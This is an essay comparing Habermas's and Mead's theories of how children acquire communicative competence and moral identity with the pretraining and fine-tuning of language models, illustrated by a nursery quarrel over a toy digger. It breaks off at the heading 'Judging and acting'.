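# Socialization into communicative competence and the training of language models

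## What is being compared

Communicative competence is the ability to use utterances to reach understanding with other people, which takes more than forming correct sentences. The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), building on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, held that people acquire this ability, along with a moral identity, by growing up among others who talk to them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead come to produce fluent language because their developers train them to predict text and then adjust them with feedback.

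Suppose Lena, who is four, pulls a toy digger out of Tom's hands at nursery. An adult asks her why, and Lena says she wanted it. The adult tells her that isn't a good enough reason, because Tom wanted it too and was still playing with it. Lena now has to find a better reason, give the digger back, or accept Tom and the adult being cross with her. When somebody takes something from her next week, she will ask them why.

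Suppose a word-for-word transcript of the quarrel ends up in a language model's training data. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure corrects the prediction. Training treats Lena's excuse and the adult's objection alike, as words to predict. Unlike Lena, the model is not asked to justify something it did or told that its justification is inadequate.

Both Lena and the model may end up able to talk sensibly about taking toys. The dispute is about whether predicting text, or the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, makes reaching understanding with others part of who the model is as a speaker.

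Habermas died on 14 March 2026 (NPR, *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, 2026). In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) finds no systematic engagement with generative AI in his work. The comparison therefore comes from others, and he might not have approved of it. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he argued that the Google DeepMind researchers who had named a tool for mediating deliberation after him had misunderstood his theory.

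### From grammar to communicative competence

Habermas had a personal reason to think about speech, because he was born with a cleft palate and had a speech impediment. The Irish Times' *Jürgen Habermas, German philosopher and sociologist, dies aged 96* (2026) reports that in later life he recalled struggling to make himself understood and called spoken language "a layer of commonality without which we as individuals cannot exist".

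He started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of the rules of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. By this standard Lena is competent if she can form and understand sentences like "I wanted it", even if she can't use them to settle anything with Tom.

Habermas widened Chomsky's term "competence" in two articles of 1970. In *Towards a theory of communicative competence* he rejected three assumptions he found in Chomsky's account. "Monologism" is the assumption that each speaker carries the whole apparatus of language alone, so that a conversation is just an exchange of signals between two separate owners of the same rule system. "A priorism" places the basic stock of meanings before all experience. "Elementarism" treats every meaning in every language as a combination of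 items from one finite set. Habermas argued instead that some universal features of meaning depend on the conditions that make socialization possible. He also argued that a speaker needs expressions that make dialogue possible, among them "I" and "you". His notion of competence therefore included upbringing from the start, which makes a speaker with no upbringing an awkward case for it.

The companion article, *On Systematically Distorted Communication* (1970), examined the same subject through the failures of communication that psychoanalysts deal with. The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), an English edition of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1971 and related essays, gives the example of a woman who deceives herself about her feelings for her husband. Her grammar may be perfect, but something has gone wrong between her and her husband that a theory of grammar cannot describe.

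Competence in this wider sense is know-how, a skill that speakers have mostly without being able to state the rules they follow. Habermas adopted Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule in complete isolation, because someone else must at least in principle be able to check whether the person is following it correctly. Competent speakers must therefore be able to assess one another. The adult's "that will not do" is such a check, and Lena would be making one herself if she pointed out that the adult had mixed up the two children.

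Language teachers mostly know the phrase "communicative competence" from the linguist Dell Hymes rather than from Habermas. Schmenk recounts in *Myths of Origin* that Hymes was concerned with children who have language problems, and found that a linguistics built around Chomsky's "ideal speaker-listener" had no basic science to offer them. His complaint resembles Habermas's, but the theory of validity claims comes from Habermas alone.

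### Validity claims

Tom says, "I was still playing with it." He seems to be reporting a fact, but Lena can reject what he says in more than one way. She can say that he had left the digger on the floor and gone off. She can say that he has no right to complain, because the digger belongs to the nursery and he has had it all morning. Or she can say that he doesn't care about the digger and only wants it because she has it.

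Each of Lena's replies disputes something Tom implied by speaking. Habermas called these implied commitments validity claims, which the hearer may ask the speaker to justify. ("Validity" here is unrelated to logical validity.) Lena's first reply disputes the claim to truth, that things in the world are as Tom describes them. Her second disputes the claim to rightness, that his complaint fits the norms between the children. Her third disputes the claim to sincerity, that he means what he says. Tom raised all three claims at once. In the Princeton lectures Habermas counted a fourth claim, that the utterance is intelligible, but he had dropped it by the time of his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981).

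Speakers implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons if asked, and hearers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, are always free to answer yes or no. Habermas built this into his theory of meaning, which holds that to understand an utterance is to know what would make it acceptable. On this view, a child with no idea what could count for or against "I was still playing with it" has not understood the sentence, however well she repeats it. In an interview published as Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas's *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016), Habermas said that speakers, while they talk, take for granted that they mean what they say and must answer for their claims with reasons, but he recognized that this is often untrue of real conversations.

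Speakers back up the three claims in different ways. For truth, Tom offers grounds, such as that the adult saw him or that half a load of sand is still in the scoop. For rightness, he offers a justification, such as the rule that whoever is using a toy may finish. If Lena accepts the rule, the dispute ends. Otherwise they discuss the rule itself, moving from ordinary talk to what Habermas called discourse, in which people examine a disputed claim by asking for the reasons behind it. Most disagreements don't reach discourse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people usually repair them by clarifying a word or reminding each other of something they both know.

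Sincerity is different because argument does little to establish it. If Tom insists that he really wants the digger, Lena can doubt that he means this too. His later actions are what support his claim. If he gets the digger back and drops it in the sandpit at once, Lena was right about him. Habermas, in *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, therefore listed "action consequences" beside argument as means of making claims good, and Monti describes the test for sincerity as consistency between a speaker's actions and the inner states the speaker professes. This test takes time, and the speaker must still be there afterwards, with opportunities to act against his or her own words.

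Philosophers have criticized this scheme. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, complains that Habermas never defined "validity claim" precisely, and said only that truth is one such claim and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorschel's observation that a hearer may also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and calls the argument for exactly three claims circular. These objections are serious for a theory of meaning, but less so for a comparison between children and models, which needs only the observation that people hold one another to account for at least the truth, rightness and sincerity of what they say.

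### Communicative and strategic action

Suppose Lena still wants the digger. She could argue that Tom has had a long turn and that turns should be equal, and let him decide whether to accept this. She could also offer him her biscuit or threaten not to invite him to her birthday party. Any of these may get her the digger, but the biscuit and the threat work through what Tom wants and fears, whether or not he finds her demand reasonable.

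Habermas distinguishes communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate their actions by making claims that each is free to accept or reject for reasons. In strategic action, a person treats other people's responses as means or obstacles to his or her own success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a snowed-in road. Neighbours may talk it over, each open to changing his or her mind, and agree to take turns clearing it. A rich recluse whose aim is already fixed could instead call the mayor and hint that a campaign donation depends on getting the road ploughed.

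Strategic action is not wrong in itself. Buyers and sellers in a market openly act strategically. According to Habermas, when understanding fails, people can switch to strategic action, break off communication, or move to arguing about the disputed claims. Four-year-olds know all three options, though in a dispute over a toy digger they tend to grab it first.

Hidden strategy is the difficult case because a liar uses the same sentences as an honest speaker. The lie succeeds only because the hearer takes it for an ordinary claim to truth, and from this Habermas concluded that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this, and many object that he made strategic agents too selfish and solitary, since people can pursue a goal strategically on behalf of others. Several of his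 critics still keep the distinction between strategic and communicative uses. This matters for the comparison with models because, if hidden strategy and honest talk can produce the same words, a transcript of any length may not show which of them produced it.

### Performance, competence and orientation

The question "Can a language model communicate?" combines several questions. One is whether models are capable of fluent performance, meaning that they can produce sentences that fit the situation. Few people who have used a recent chatbot doubt that they can.

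Another question is whether the performance reflects competence, a dependable ability that would let a speaker raise claims, recognize a challenge to a particular claim and answer it with a relevant reason. Good performances are evidence of competence but are not the same as it. A traveller can use a few memorized phrases correctly without being able to speak the language. Monti also uses Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence, which is the correct use of linguistic forms, and functional competence, which is the use of language to get things done in the world with others. Monti credits chatbots with formal competence but denies that they have full communicative competence.

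The remaining question is about communicative orientation, a speaker's standing readiness to coordinate with others through reasons they are free to accept or reject. Competence does not guarantee this readiness. A good confidence trickster understands validity claims very well, since he has to know which ones his victim will check. According to the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), Habermas held that competence in interaction and the inner control of behaviour develop in connection with each other but remain distinct, because people's moral judgments do not coincide with how they act in conflicts.

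An orientation can be more or less a person's own. A call-centre worker who follows a courteous script gives reasons and responds patiently to objections, but may stop doing so when the shift ends. Another worker may see the same patience as part of who she is, and would be ashamed of bullying a caller even if no supervisor was listening. Only the second worker's orientation belongs to a self. Mead's theory, in which a self arises when people learn to respond to their own acts as others would, is meant to explain how people come to hold an orientation in this way. Habermas's writings on growing up suggest six conditions for it, from being answered to having a continuing life history.

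### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. These pieces are called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation with the longer text. Chatbots produce their replies this way.

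The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers inside the program, many billions of them in a large model. Different weights give different probabilities for the same text. Training means changing the weights, which are random at first and produce gibberish.

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most text. Developers collect text such as web pages, books and computer code, and run it through the program. At each point, the program computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights very slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which continues texts. If it is given the nursery transcript up to the adult's question, a base model will probably write a believable excuse for Lena. It will just as readily write the adult's rebuke, and then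 perhaps the start of an article on toddlers, because it has not yet been trained to keep to one part in the conversation.

Fine-tuning is the later stages of training, in which developers train the same weights further on material chosen for a purpose. They may use sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. They may have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to train the first model. Or they may reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. The result is an assistant whose outputs consistently express certain traits, such as helpfulness or politeness, which together form a character known as a persona.

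The weights do not change during ordinary use after training. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer often gets a better one because the objection becomes part of the text from which the program computes its next tokens. The objection changes the weights only if the developers include the conversation in further training. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones, which also adds to the text without changing the weights.

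## How Mead derives the self from interaction

George Herbert Mead (1863–1931), who taught at the University of Chicago, thought that selves arise from interaction, so an explanation of conversation should not start with two people who already have minds and know who they are. In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) he criticized the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt for explaining communication by assuming that selves exist before the social process, which left their origin unexplained. Mead started instead with creatures that interact but have no selves, and tried to show how a self could develop from what they do together.

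Charles Morris compiled the book after Mead died, using stenographic records and notes of Mead's lectures, as Corchia (2019) recounts in *The Uses of Mead in Habermas' Social Theory*. It reads like lectures because Mead keeps returning to the same examples of dogs, boxers and baseball players, and his terms shift a little each time.

### The conversation of gestures

Mead calls the beginning of an act a gesture when another animal adjusts to it, and he calls the whole exchange a conversation of gestures. When two dogs are about to fight, for example, one tenses to spring, the other shifts its footing, and the first then has to change its own position. Boxers and fencers react to each other in much the same way, without stopping to think, because the delay could get them hit. A baby and a parent also do this when the baby cries, the parent answers in a certain tone, and the cry changes.

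This requires only two creatures that are sensitive to each other's movements and an activity that involves them both. They can then adjust to each other, which was all Lena could do in her first weeks.

Mead already finds meaning in this exchange between dogs, in an unusual sense of the word. The first dog's tensing means an attack because the second dog reacts to it as the start of one. Without the second dog, it would just be the early part of a jump. Meaning therefore depends on interaction from the beginning, although neither dog is aware of the meaning. Mead does not suppose that a dog thinks, "An animal coming from this side will go for my throat."

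The dogs could not get such an idea by continuing to interact, either. When a big dog rushes at a small one, the small one runs away, but the rush does not make the big dog inclined to run away from itself. Mead thought Wundt's explanation failed at this point. Suppose gesture A goes with idea *a* in the first animal, but provokes a different gesture, B, in the second, where B goes with a different idea, *b*. However long the two animals continue, the second never acquires idea *a*.

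### Hearing oneself speak

Lena can know what her gesture means to Tom only if she reacts to it somewhat as he does. This is hard with most gestures. She can't see her own scowl, for example, and Mead remarks that actors need a mirror to see how their faces look to others. But she and Tom can both hear her voice, and people who hear how irritated they sound sometimes stop themselves.

Mead explains the mechanism with the example of a sparrow caged next to a canary. When the sparrow happens to make a note that the canary also makes, it hears itself and reacts as it does when the canary sings that note. That reaction therefore gets extra practice, and the sparrow's song gradually becomes more like the canary's, without the sparrow needing to know that it is imitating anything.

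The creature must perceive its own gesture as others do, whether by hearing or by another sense. Signers see their own hands, and Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, learned language through touch. Mead thought that signing had developed out of speech. He was wrong, since sign languages are languages in their own right, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Hearing oneself is not enough, though. A lion hears its own roar and is hardly frightened by it, and a parrot's talk means nothing to the parrot. Mead admits that a good deal of human speech resembles the roar: someone who tries to bully another person is not trying to bully himself. (Elsewhere he suggests that bullies are cowards because they arouse in themselves the fear they arouse in others, so he may not have made up his mind.)

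The sound must also give the speaker a tendency to respond as the hearer does. Mead's example is asking someone to bring a visitor a chair. If the other person is slow, you get the chair yourself, because asking had already made you half ready to do it. Mead calls a gesture a significant symbol when it affects the person making it as it affects the hearer, and he thinks language consists of such symbols.

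Mead adds that the response speakers arouse in themselves must guide what they do next. A boxer who feints feels in himself the start of his opponent's guard and aims the real punch at the gap it will leave. By contrast, an absent-minded professor starts to dress for dinner and finds himself in bed in his pyjamas. Each step followed sensibly from the one before, but he was not thinking about what he was doing.

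Mead uses "role-taking" for people's ability to respond to their own act as the other person would and to guide the act by that response. He regretted the phrase because it suggests an actor on a stage. Lena, about to say "Give it to me", can now anticipate the "no" and ask instead whether she can have the digger next. She can also do this silently, and Mead holds that thinking is this kind of inner exchange. In his example, a man who is threatened has an idea if he counts to ten and considers what the threat means, but not if he just knocks the other person down.

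Lena needs other people at this step because she can take over only a response that somebody makes. If nobody had ever refused her anything, she could not anticipate a refusal.

Mead explains significant symbols by role-taking, but it is hard to see how anyone could take another person's role without already having significant symbols. Morris raised this difficulty in 1927, years before he edited the lectures. Mead's best answer is that the process starts with sounds that creatures hear themselves make and reactions they are already capable of. This works for "chair", since both people know how to fetch one, but it works less well where the two people's responses differ. When Lena asks Tom for the digger, his part is to give it and hers is to receive it, and hearing her own voice doesn't obviously make her want to give anything. Mead says that someone who is ready to pay out money arouses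 in himself the attitude of the person receiving it, but he gives little explanation of how this happens. Practice in both roles would help, and Mead says children get that practice when they play.

### Play and the game

Mead calls a child's pretend play, when she plays alone, the simplest form of being another to oneself. She offers herself something and buys it, gives herself a letter and takes it away, or arrests herself as a policeman. She speaks as one character and answers as another, which gives the first character something to reply to. Dogs also play, and hold back their bites when they do, but they don't pretend to be someone else.

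The roles come from particular people around the child, especially those she depends on. Lena can play the nursery teacher because a nursery teacher has talked to her. Afterwards she can keep up both sides of an exchange and speak to herself as the teacher would. In his 1922 article *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol*, Mead describes the child carrying on this conversation in an "inner forum" and so becoming a social being in her own experience.

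In play, these roles stay unconnected. Lena is a shopkeeper until she gets bored, and then she is a horse. Her role at one moment does not determine her role at the next. Mead considers this the charm of childhood but also its inadequacy, because nobody can count on a small child.

An organized game requires more. Hide-and-seek is an easy case because it has only two roles, hiding and hunting, but baseball is harder. A fielder who picks up the ball has to throw it to whichever teammate can put the runner out, and to do this well he must know what several other players are about to do and what they expect of him. Mead says the player must have the responses of every position as part of his own, although he needs only three or four in mind at any moment. The positions fit together because the team has a common aim, so a player who is ready to throw also knows how a teammate will catch.

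The rules of a game describe how its positions fit together. A player in a given position can demand certain responses from the others and knows what they can demand from him. Mead noticed how much children enjoy this, and that they make up rules on the spot to get out of difficulties. After learning to play games, a child can act according to an arrangement of roles, not just in response to the last person who spoke to her, and others can rely on her. Interaction is needed because a position, such as catcher, consists of what other players may expect from whoever occupies it.

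### The generalized other

The fielder now responds to the team as a whole rather than to one teammate after another. Mead calls the team's organized set of attitudes the generalized other, and he extends the idea to whole communities, whose expectations a person learns to apply to himself or herself.

Mead's example is property. A dog will fight any dog that tries to take its bone, but it does not take the other dog's attitude. A man who says "This is my property" appeals to a response he shares with everyone in a community where property exists, including the person he is talking to. He expects others to leave his things alone, and he knows they expect the same of him. At first, Lena holds on to the digger as the dog holds on to its bone. When she can say "I had it first" and recognize the same words as a reason when Tom says them, she is relying on how anyone at the nursery would see it.

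Some of these groups are concrete, such as a club or a political party, and others are abstract, such as all debtors. According to Mead, the widest includes everyone who can use significant symbols to communicate, an idea that invites comparison with a language model trained on the writing of millions of people. He says that people thinking abstractly take the attitude of the generalized other towards themselves without picturing anyone in particular. People with a settled set of such attitudes have character in the moral sense.

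Taking over a group's expectations does not necessarily give a person independent judgment. A gang has organized expectations too, and a boy who takes them over becomes dependable by the gang's standards. Mead's own example of the party member, who reacts to the rest of society as the party does, hardly shows independent judgment either. A person who has internalized a group's norms can hold himself to them but may still be unable to judge whether they are good, which is why Habermas later added a theory of moral stages.

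### The "I" and the "me"

Mead distinguishes two phases of the self, because a self made only of the generalized other would be a copy of its community. The "me" is the organized attitudes of others that a person has taken over. The "I" is the person's response to them. When a ball comes to the fielder, his teammates expect him to throw it, and their expectations are present in him as the "me". His actual throw is the "I". It may be brilliant or an error, and Mead insists that nobody, including the fielder, knows which until he has thrown.

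Nobody can observe the "I" directly. By the time speakers notice what they said, they are remembering it, and the speaker they remember has become part of the "me". Mead says that he cannot turn around quickly enough to catch himself. The "I" enters experience only as a historical figure, even if that figure is the person who spoke a second ago.

The "me" depends directly on interaction, and the "I" depends on it indirectly, because it is a response to the "me". Dogs have neither. A child who has both can feel what everyone expects and then do it, refuse, or propose something nobody had thought of, which games alone do not explain. Lena might suggest, for example, that Tom drives the digger while she fetches the sand. Mead says that without these two phases of the self there would be no conscious responsibility and nothing new in experience.

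Readers usually take the "I" to be the creative part of the self and the "me" to be the social and conservative part. In *Meadian Reflections on the Existential Ambivalence of Human Selfhood*, Susen (2010) adds several other contrasts to this reading, among them freedom and control, and unpredictability and predictability. The contrast between unpredictability and predictability shows a weakness in Mead's account. Mead finds the novelty of the "I" even in walking, where each step turns out slightly different from what the walker expected. But a stumble is unpredictable too. For Lena's answer to the other children to be more than a surprise, she has to give it for reasons, and Mead says little about what it takes to answer for reasons.

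### Habermas's corrections

Habermas took up Mead's theory in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). According to Carreira da Silva, in *G. H. Mead. A System in a State of Flux*, Habermas treated Mead as one of the founders of sociology and credited him with shifting its focus from purposive to communicative action. Mead had studied language as a means of coordinating action and bringing up children, but Habermas complained that Mead had left it "largely unanalyzed as a medium for reaching understanding".

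Mead had said that a significant symbol calls out the same response in both people. In a passage of 1967 that Corchia quotes, Habermas argued that a symbol has an identical meaning only if the speakers expect the same response from each other. Uniform responses that an observer can establish are not enough. Suppose a bell rings at the nursery and Lena and Tom both run to the door, but Lena thinks the bell means lunch and Tom thinks it means that the parents have arrived. An observer would record the same response, even though the bell means different things to the two children. If its shared meaning were lunch, Lena would expect Tom to go in to eat and would know that he expected the same of her.

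In 1967 Habermas credited Mead with this insight and used it against Morris. By 1981 he thought that Mead had not properly distinguished interaction through symbols from interaction under norms, and he used Wittgenstein's argument about rules to repair this.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose Lena has said "mine" of her coat, her cup and the biscuit in her hand. These uses fit both the rule that "mine" applies to what belongs to her and the rule that it applies to whatever she is holding. Now she says "mine" of the digger. Is she misusing the word, or correctly following the second rule? Her earlier uses can't settle this, because they fit both rules, and neither can her feeling of being right, since she would have it even if she were wrong.

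Tom can object that the digger belongs to the nursery, treating Lena's claim that it is hers as a mistake in using the word. His objection is a correction only if he knows how to use the word himself, and since he might be the one who is wrong, Lena must be able to correct him in turn. For Habermas, then, a symbol has the same meaning for two people when each can follow the rule for using it and can accept or reject the other's use. Accepting or rejecting a use is the simplest form of a yes/no position. This also changes role-taking. Lena now anticipates both what Tom will do and that he may tell her she is wrong, and she can learn to make the same objection to herself.

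Distinguishing a shove from an objection improves on Mead, who treats both simply as responses. A child who is shoved whenever she grabs a toy learns little more than to grab it when nobody is near, whereas an objection gives her something she could dispute.

It is less clear how much the argument proves about childhood. Philosophers disagree about whether following a rule requires other people. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read Wittgenstein as allowing that someone who had always lived alone could follow rules, provided that others could in principle find out what they were. And even if competent speakers must be able to correct one another, it doesn't follow that they became competent by being corrected. Wittgenstein's argument concerns what the ability consists in, while Mead's steps are a hypothesis about how people acquire it, which has to be supported by studying children.

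Habermas also accused Mead of "moving in a circle". On Habermas's reading, Mead used the generalized other to explain how the species acquired norms as well as how a child does. Lena can take over the norms of her nursery because the adults there already have some, but the first human beings had nobody to take norms over from. Habermas used the sociologist Émile Durkheim's theory of religion to supply the missing explanation. Carreira da Silva is not convinced that Mead's theory needed this addition, and finds the beginnings of an answer in Mead's view of evolution as a gradual growth of rationality. The circularity matters little for an account of upbringing, because every child is born among people who already have norms.

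Scholars also dispute whether Habermas reads Mead accurately. Corchia counts more than fifty writings in which Habermas mentions Mead, but says that Habermas examined only *Mind, Self, and Society* thoroughly, and that he deliberately took theories apart and reassembled them for his own purposes. The sociologist Hans Joas, whom Carreira da Silva cites with approval, objects that Habermas reduces Mead's symbols to a language of signals, although Mead's works extend to scientific and political discussion. The property example supports Joas, since a man who appeals to his rights is doing more than signalling. So does the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, in which a person making a significant gesture must already anticipate the other's response. Mead had already described the mutual expectations, at least in outline, and Habermas added the hearer who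 can say that the speaker has made a mistake.

### Henrich's objection

The German philosopher Dieter Henrich (1927–2022) developed a more basic objection in the 1960s, in his work on Johann Gottlieb Fichte. It applies to any theory on which people become aware of themselves by attending to something and recognizing it as themselves. Henrich argued that to recognize it, they must already know that it is them. The theory therefore presupposes the self-awareness it was meant to explain.

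The physicist Ernst Mach, tired after a night on the train, once got into a bus and saw a man getting in at the other end. He thought the man looked like a shabby schoolmaster, then realized he was seeing himself in a mirror. A closer look at the man's coat would not have told Mach this unless he could connect the coat with himself.

Mead writes of "the reaching of self-consciousness through the other" in *Mind, Self, and Society*, and this seems to put Lena in Mach's position. Tom shouts, "You took it!" Lena can learn something about herself from his anger only if she grasps that "you" means her. Listening to her own voice doesn't help unless she hears it as her own. Memory, on which Mead relies for the "I", doesn't help either, because she would have to know that the girl she remembers grabbing the digger was Lena, and that she is Lena. It seems she must have some acquaintance with herself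 that she did not get from anyone else.

Habermas answered, most fully in his essay *Individuation through Socialization* (1988), that the circle arises from picturing the self as an observer inspecting an object. Mach on the bus fits that picture, but Lena doesn't, because Tom is talking to her. She takes the role his "you" gives her when she answers "I didn't" or hands the digger back, without first having to search the nursery for the person he means and discover that it is herself. On this view, people learn to call themselves "I" as they learn that others call them "you", and the skill of switching between the two doesn't depend on first looking inward.

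This deals with the mirror, but perhaps not with the objection. Lena still has to respond when Tom speaks to her and not when he speaks to the boy beside her. Manfred Frank, a student of Henrich's, has continued to argue against Habermas that a person can take the role of the one addressed only if she is already familiar with herself. A defender of Habermas can reply that turning round when called is a bodily skill, which babies and dogs have, and that it involves no knowledge of a self. The two sides then disagree about whether such skills already contain a faint self-awareness, which more examples of conversation won't settle.

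Mead says that a man alone has access to his own toothache, but he reserves the term "self-consciousness" for the ability to call out in oneself the responses of the group. He could therefore compromise by allowing that Lena feels her own pains, and even feels them as hers, before anyone has taught her to see herself as others do. His theory would then claim less, because interaction would explain how she comes to know herself as someone others can hold to account, but not why there was anyone there to feel the pain. Habermas would find this hard to accept, because he wanted self-consciousness to form from the outside in. Experiments with infants can show how early children respond to being spoken to, but they cannot easily show whether a baby who responds is aware of herself in Henrich's sense.

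## How Habermas links socialization to moral identity

Habermas added a theory of moral stages to Mead's account. He took it from developmental psychology, mainly from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), who studied how people's reasons for their moral judgments change as they grow up.

In *Moral Development and Ego Identity*, a lecture he gave in Frankfurt in July 1974, Habermas used Kohlberg's stages to work out what a person must learn to have an identity of her own. He meant the ability to remain one consistent person through conflicting demands and changing periods of life. He didn't think growing up guarantees this ability, and said people usually fall short of it. He returned to the subject in the essay *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), this time drawing on another American psychologist, Robert Selman. Corchia lists Kohlberg and Selman among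 the regular guests at Habermas's institute in Starnberg.

### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg told people stories in which every choice breaks some rule, and asked what the character should do and why. In the best-known story, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the chemist who sells it refuses to lower the price. Should Heinz steal it? Kohlberg scored the reasons, not the answer. "No, because he'll go to prison" and "Yes, because he'll get into trouble if he lets her die" belong to the same stage.

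Kohlberg distinguished six stages of moral judgment, two at each of three levels. At the preconventional level, people judge an act by what it will bring them. At the conventional level, they judge it by what their family, group or country expects. At the postconventional level, they look for principles they could defend to anyone, whatever their own group thinks.

Kohlberg held that people pass through the stages in order and never skip one. Habermas agreed but thought Kohlberg had not shown why the stages come in this order. He tried to derive the order from what children can do in interaction.

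Habermas began with how much of social life a child understands. A preschool child understands particular wishes and actions, such as that Tom wants the digger and the adult wants Lena to give it back. An older child also understands roles and norms, which consist of expectations that people expect each other to have. An adolescent can also use norms to judge norms, asking whether people ought to have them.

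He then added reciprocity. Two people's relationship is completely reciprocal if each may expect the same of the other, as when children take turns. It is incompletely reciprocal if their expectations differ but fit together, as between teacher and pupil. Habermas thought some reciprocity belongs to all interaction, so people could agree on it as a moral point of view whatever their background.

Habermas derives Kohlberg's first two stages from the kinds of reciprocity open to a child who understands only particular actions. Incomplete reciprocity gives stage 1, obeying whoever can punish you, and complete reciprocity gives stage 2, exchanging favours. The derivation is less tidy for the higher stages. Habermas gets both conventional stages from incomplete reciprocity, and separates them by whether the child is thinking of particular people or of a whole system of norms. He separates the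 postconventional stages by another criterion, how far people can discuss their needs. These changes of criterion raise the suspicion that he fitted the derivation to stages he already had in mind. He admitted that he was only sketching the derivation, and called the hierarchy behind it a conjecture.

Habermas also added a seventh stage to Kohlberg's six. At stage 6, each person works out alone whether everybody could accept a norm. At stage 7, people examine the norm together and may also question what they take their own needs to be. In such a conversation, Lena might discover that she never much wanted the digger and had grabbed it because she wanted Tom to play with her. She would not have found this out if she had only weighed her wish for the digger against his.

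### Selman's levels of perspective-taking

To find out whose point of view children could take, Selman asked them about Holly, a girl who has promised her father not to climb trees and then meets a friend whose kitten is stuck in one. From about five to nine, children know that Holly and her father may see the matter differently, but they consider only one view at a time. From about seven to twelve, they understand that Holly can see herself as her father sees her, and they expect him to understand why she climbed. From about ten to fifteen, they can consider the relationship between Holly and her father as a third person would. The age ranges overlap because children reach these stages at different ages.

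In the 1983 essay, Habermas connected these levels with the switching between "I" and "you" that children practise in conversation. When Lena applies this switching to actions as well as talk, she can see her grabbing from Tom's side. To understand a norm, she also needs the position of an onlooker, the "she" or "he" others talk about. From that position she can see that the norm "whoever is using it may finish" applies to both of them and would still apply if they changed places.

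Habermas then matched the perspectives with kinds of interaction and with Kohlberg's stages. The postconventional row goes beyond the levels he took from Selman. He now described stage 6 itself as procedural, so he no longer needed a seventh stage.

| Level | Perspectives the child can coordinate | Interaction this permits | Idea of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | Her own and that of the person she is dealing with | Obeying someone powerful; cooperating for advantage | Stage 1: do as you are told. Stage 2: give and get in equal measure |
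| Conventional | Both of these, and an onlooker's view of them | Filling a role in a group; following norms that bind everyone | Stage 3: live up to your role. Stage 4: uphold the existing norms |
| Postconventional | All of these, and a view of the norms themselves as open to question | Discourse about disputed norms | Stage 5: follow general principles. Stage 6: accept only norms that survive a fair discussion among those affected |

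The perspectives give a child access to an idea of justice, but they don't make her just, because a girl who can see things from Tom's point of view can also use that ability to work out how best to annoy him.

### One norm at three levels

When Lena is four, an adult tells her to give the digger back or go indoors. Lena understands the norm "do not take what is another's" as what this adult wants, and going indoors as what will happen if she disobeys. Habermas says that children at this level do not yet separate natural from social causes and understand both as the expression of somebody's wishes, so Lena may think that the rain wants her indoors too. If the adult leaves, she no longer has a reason to obey, unless she has noticed that Tom leaves her things alone when she leaves his alone.

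By nine, Lena has noticed that adults also ask before they borrow things, so the norm cannot just be a wish that adults impose on children. Corchia describes this change in Habermas's account of roles, in which the child discovers that a role's force comes from the will of the group, not from her parents' authority. Lena used to think that taking the digger was wrong because the adult scolded her. She now thinks that it was already wrong, and that the adult scolded her for that reason. She can distinguish what she ought to do from what someone merely wants, and can feel ashamed of a theft that nobody saw.

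At seventeen she works in a bakery on Saturdays, where all the staff take cakes home without paying and expect her to do the same. If the group's expectations were her only standard, she would have to join in. But she can ask what the norm against taking other people's things is for, and answer that people need to be able to count on what they have, which is why the staff would object if the owner took their wages. She may also think that this reason hardly applies to the bread he throws away each evening, and tell him so. She now holds the norm for reasons she could give to the staff, the owner or anyone else, and she can use them to judge where it might need changing.

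### Gilligan's objection

Kohlberg based his stages on a study of boys. The American psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken one way of thinking about morality for the whole of it. She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than property. Amy suggested that Heinz could borrow the money, or that he and his wife could talk to the chemist. She worried that if he stole the drug and went to prison, his wife might get sicker with nobody to look after her. Amy scored about a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan thought Amy was reasoning just as seriously, but about how to keep relationships going rather than whose right was stronger.

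Gilligan's suggestion that this divides women from men has held up poorly. In 2000, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined many later studies and found only small differences between the sexes. But Gilligan's objection to the scale doesn't depend on a sex difference, because the scale could undervalue Amy's reasoning even if boys used it just as often.

Habermas replied in the 1983 essay that Kohlberg's critics had confused two tasks, justifying a norm and applying it to a particular case. To apply a norm well, people must notice who is involved and what they need, and he assigned much of what Gilligan called care to this second task. He later added that justice and solidarity belong together. If people become individuals only through their relationships, a morality that protects individuals has to protect those relationships too.

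The distinction covers the case in which Lena has a right to her turn but lets Tom keep the digger because his mother is in hospital. It fits Amy less well, because she rejected the problem as Kohlberg had set it. He asked which of two claims should win, and she wanted to know why nobody was talking to the chemist. Amy, unlike the other child, proposed a conversation, so her answer counts against Kohlberg more than against Habermas, who had himself complained that people at stage 6 reason alone.

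### Judging and acting

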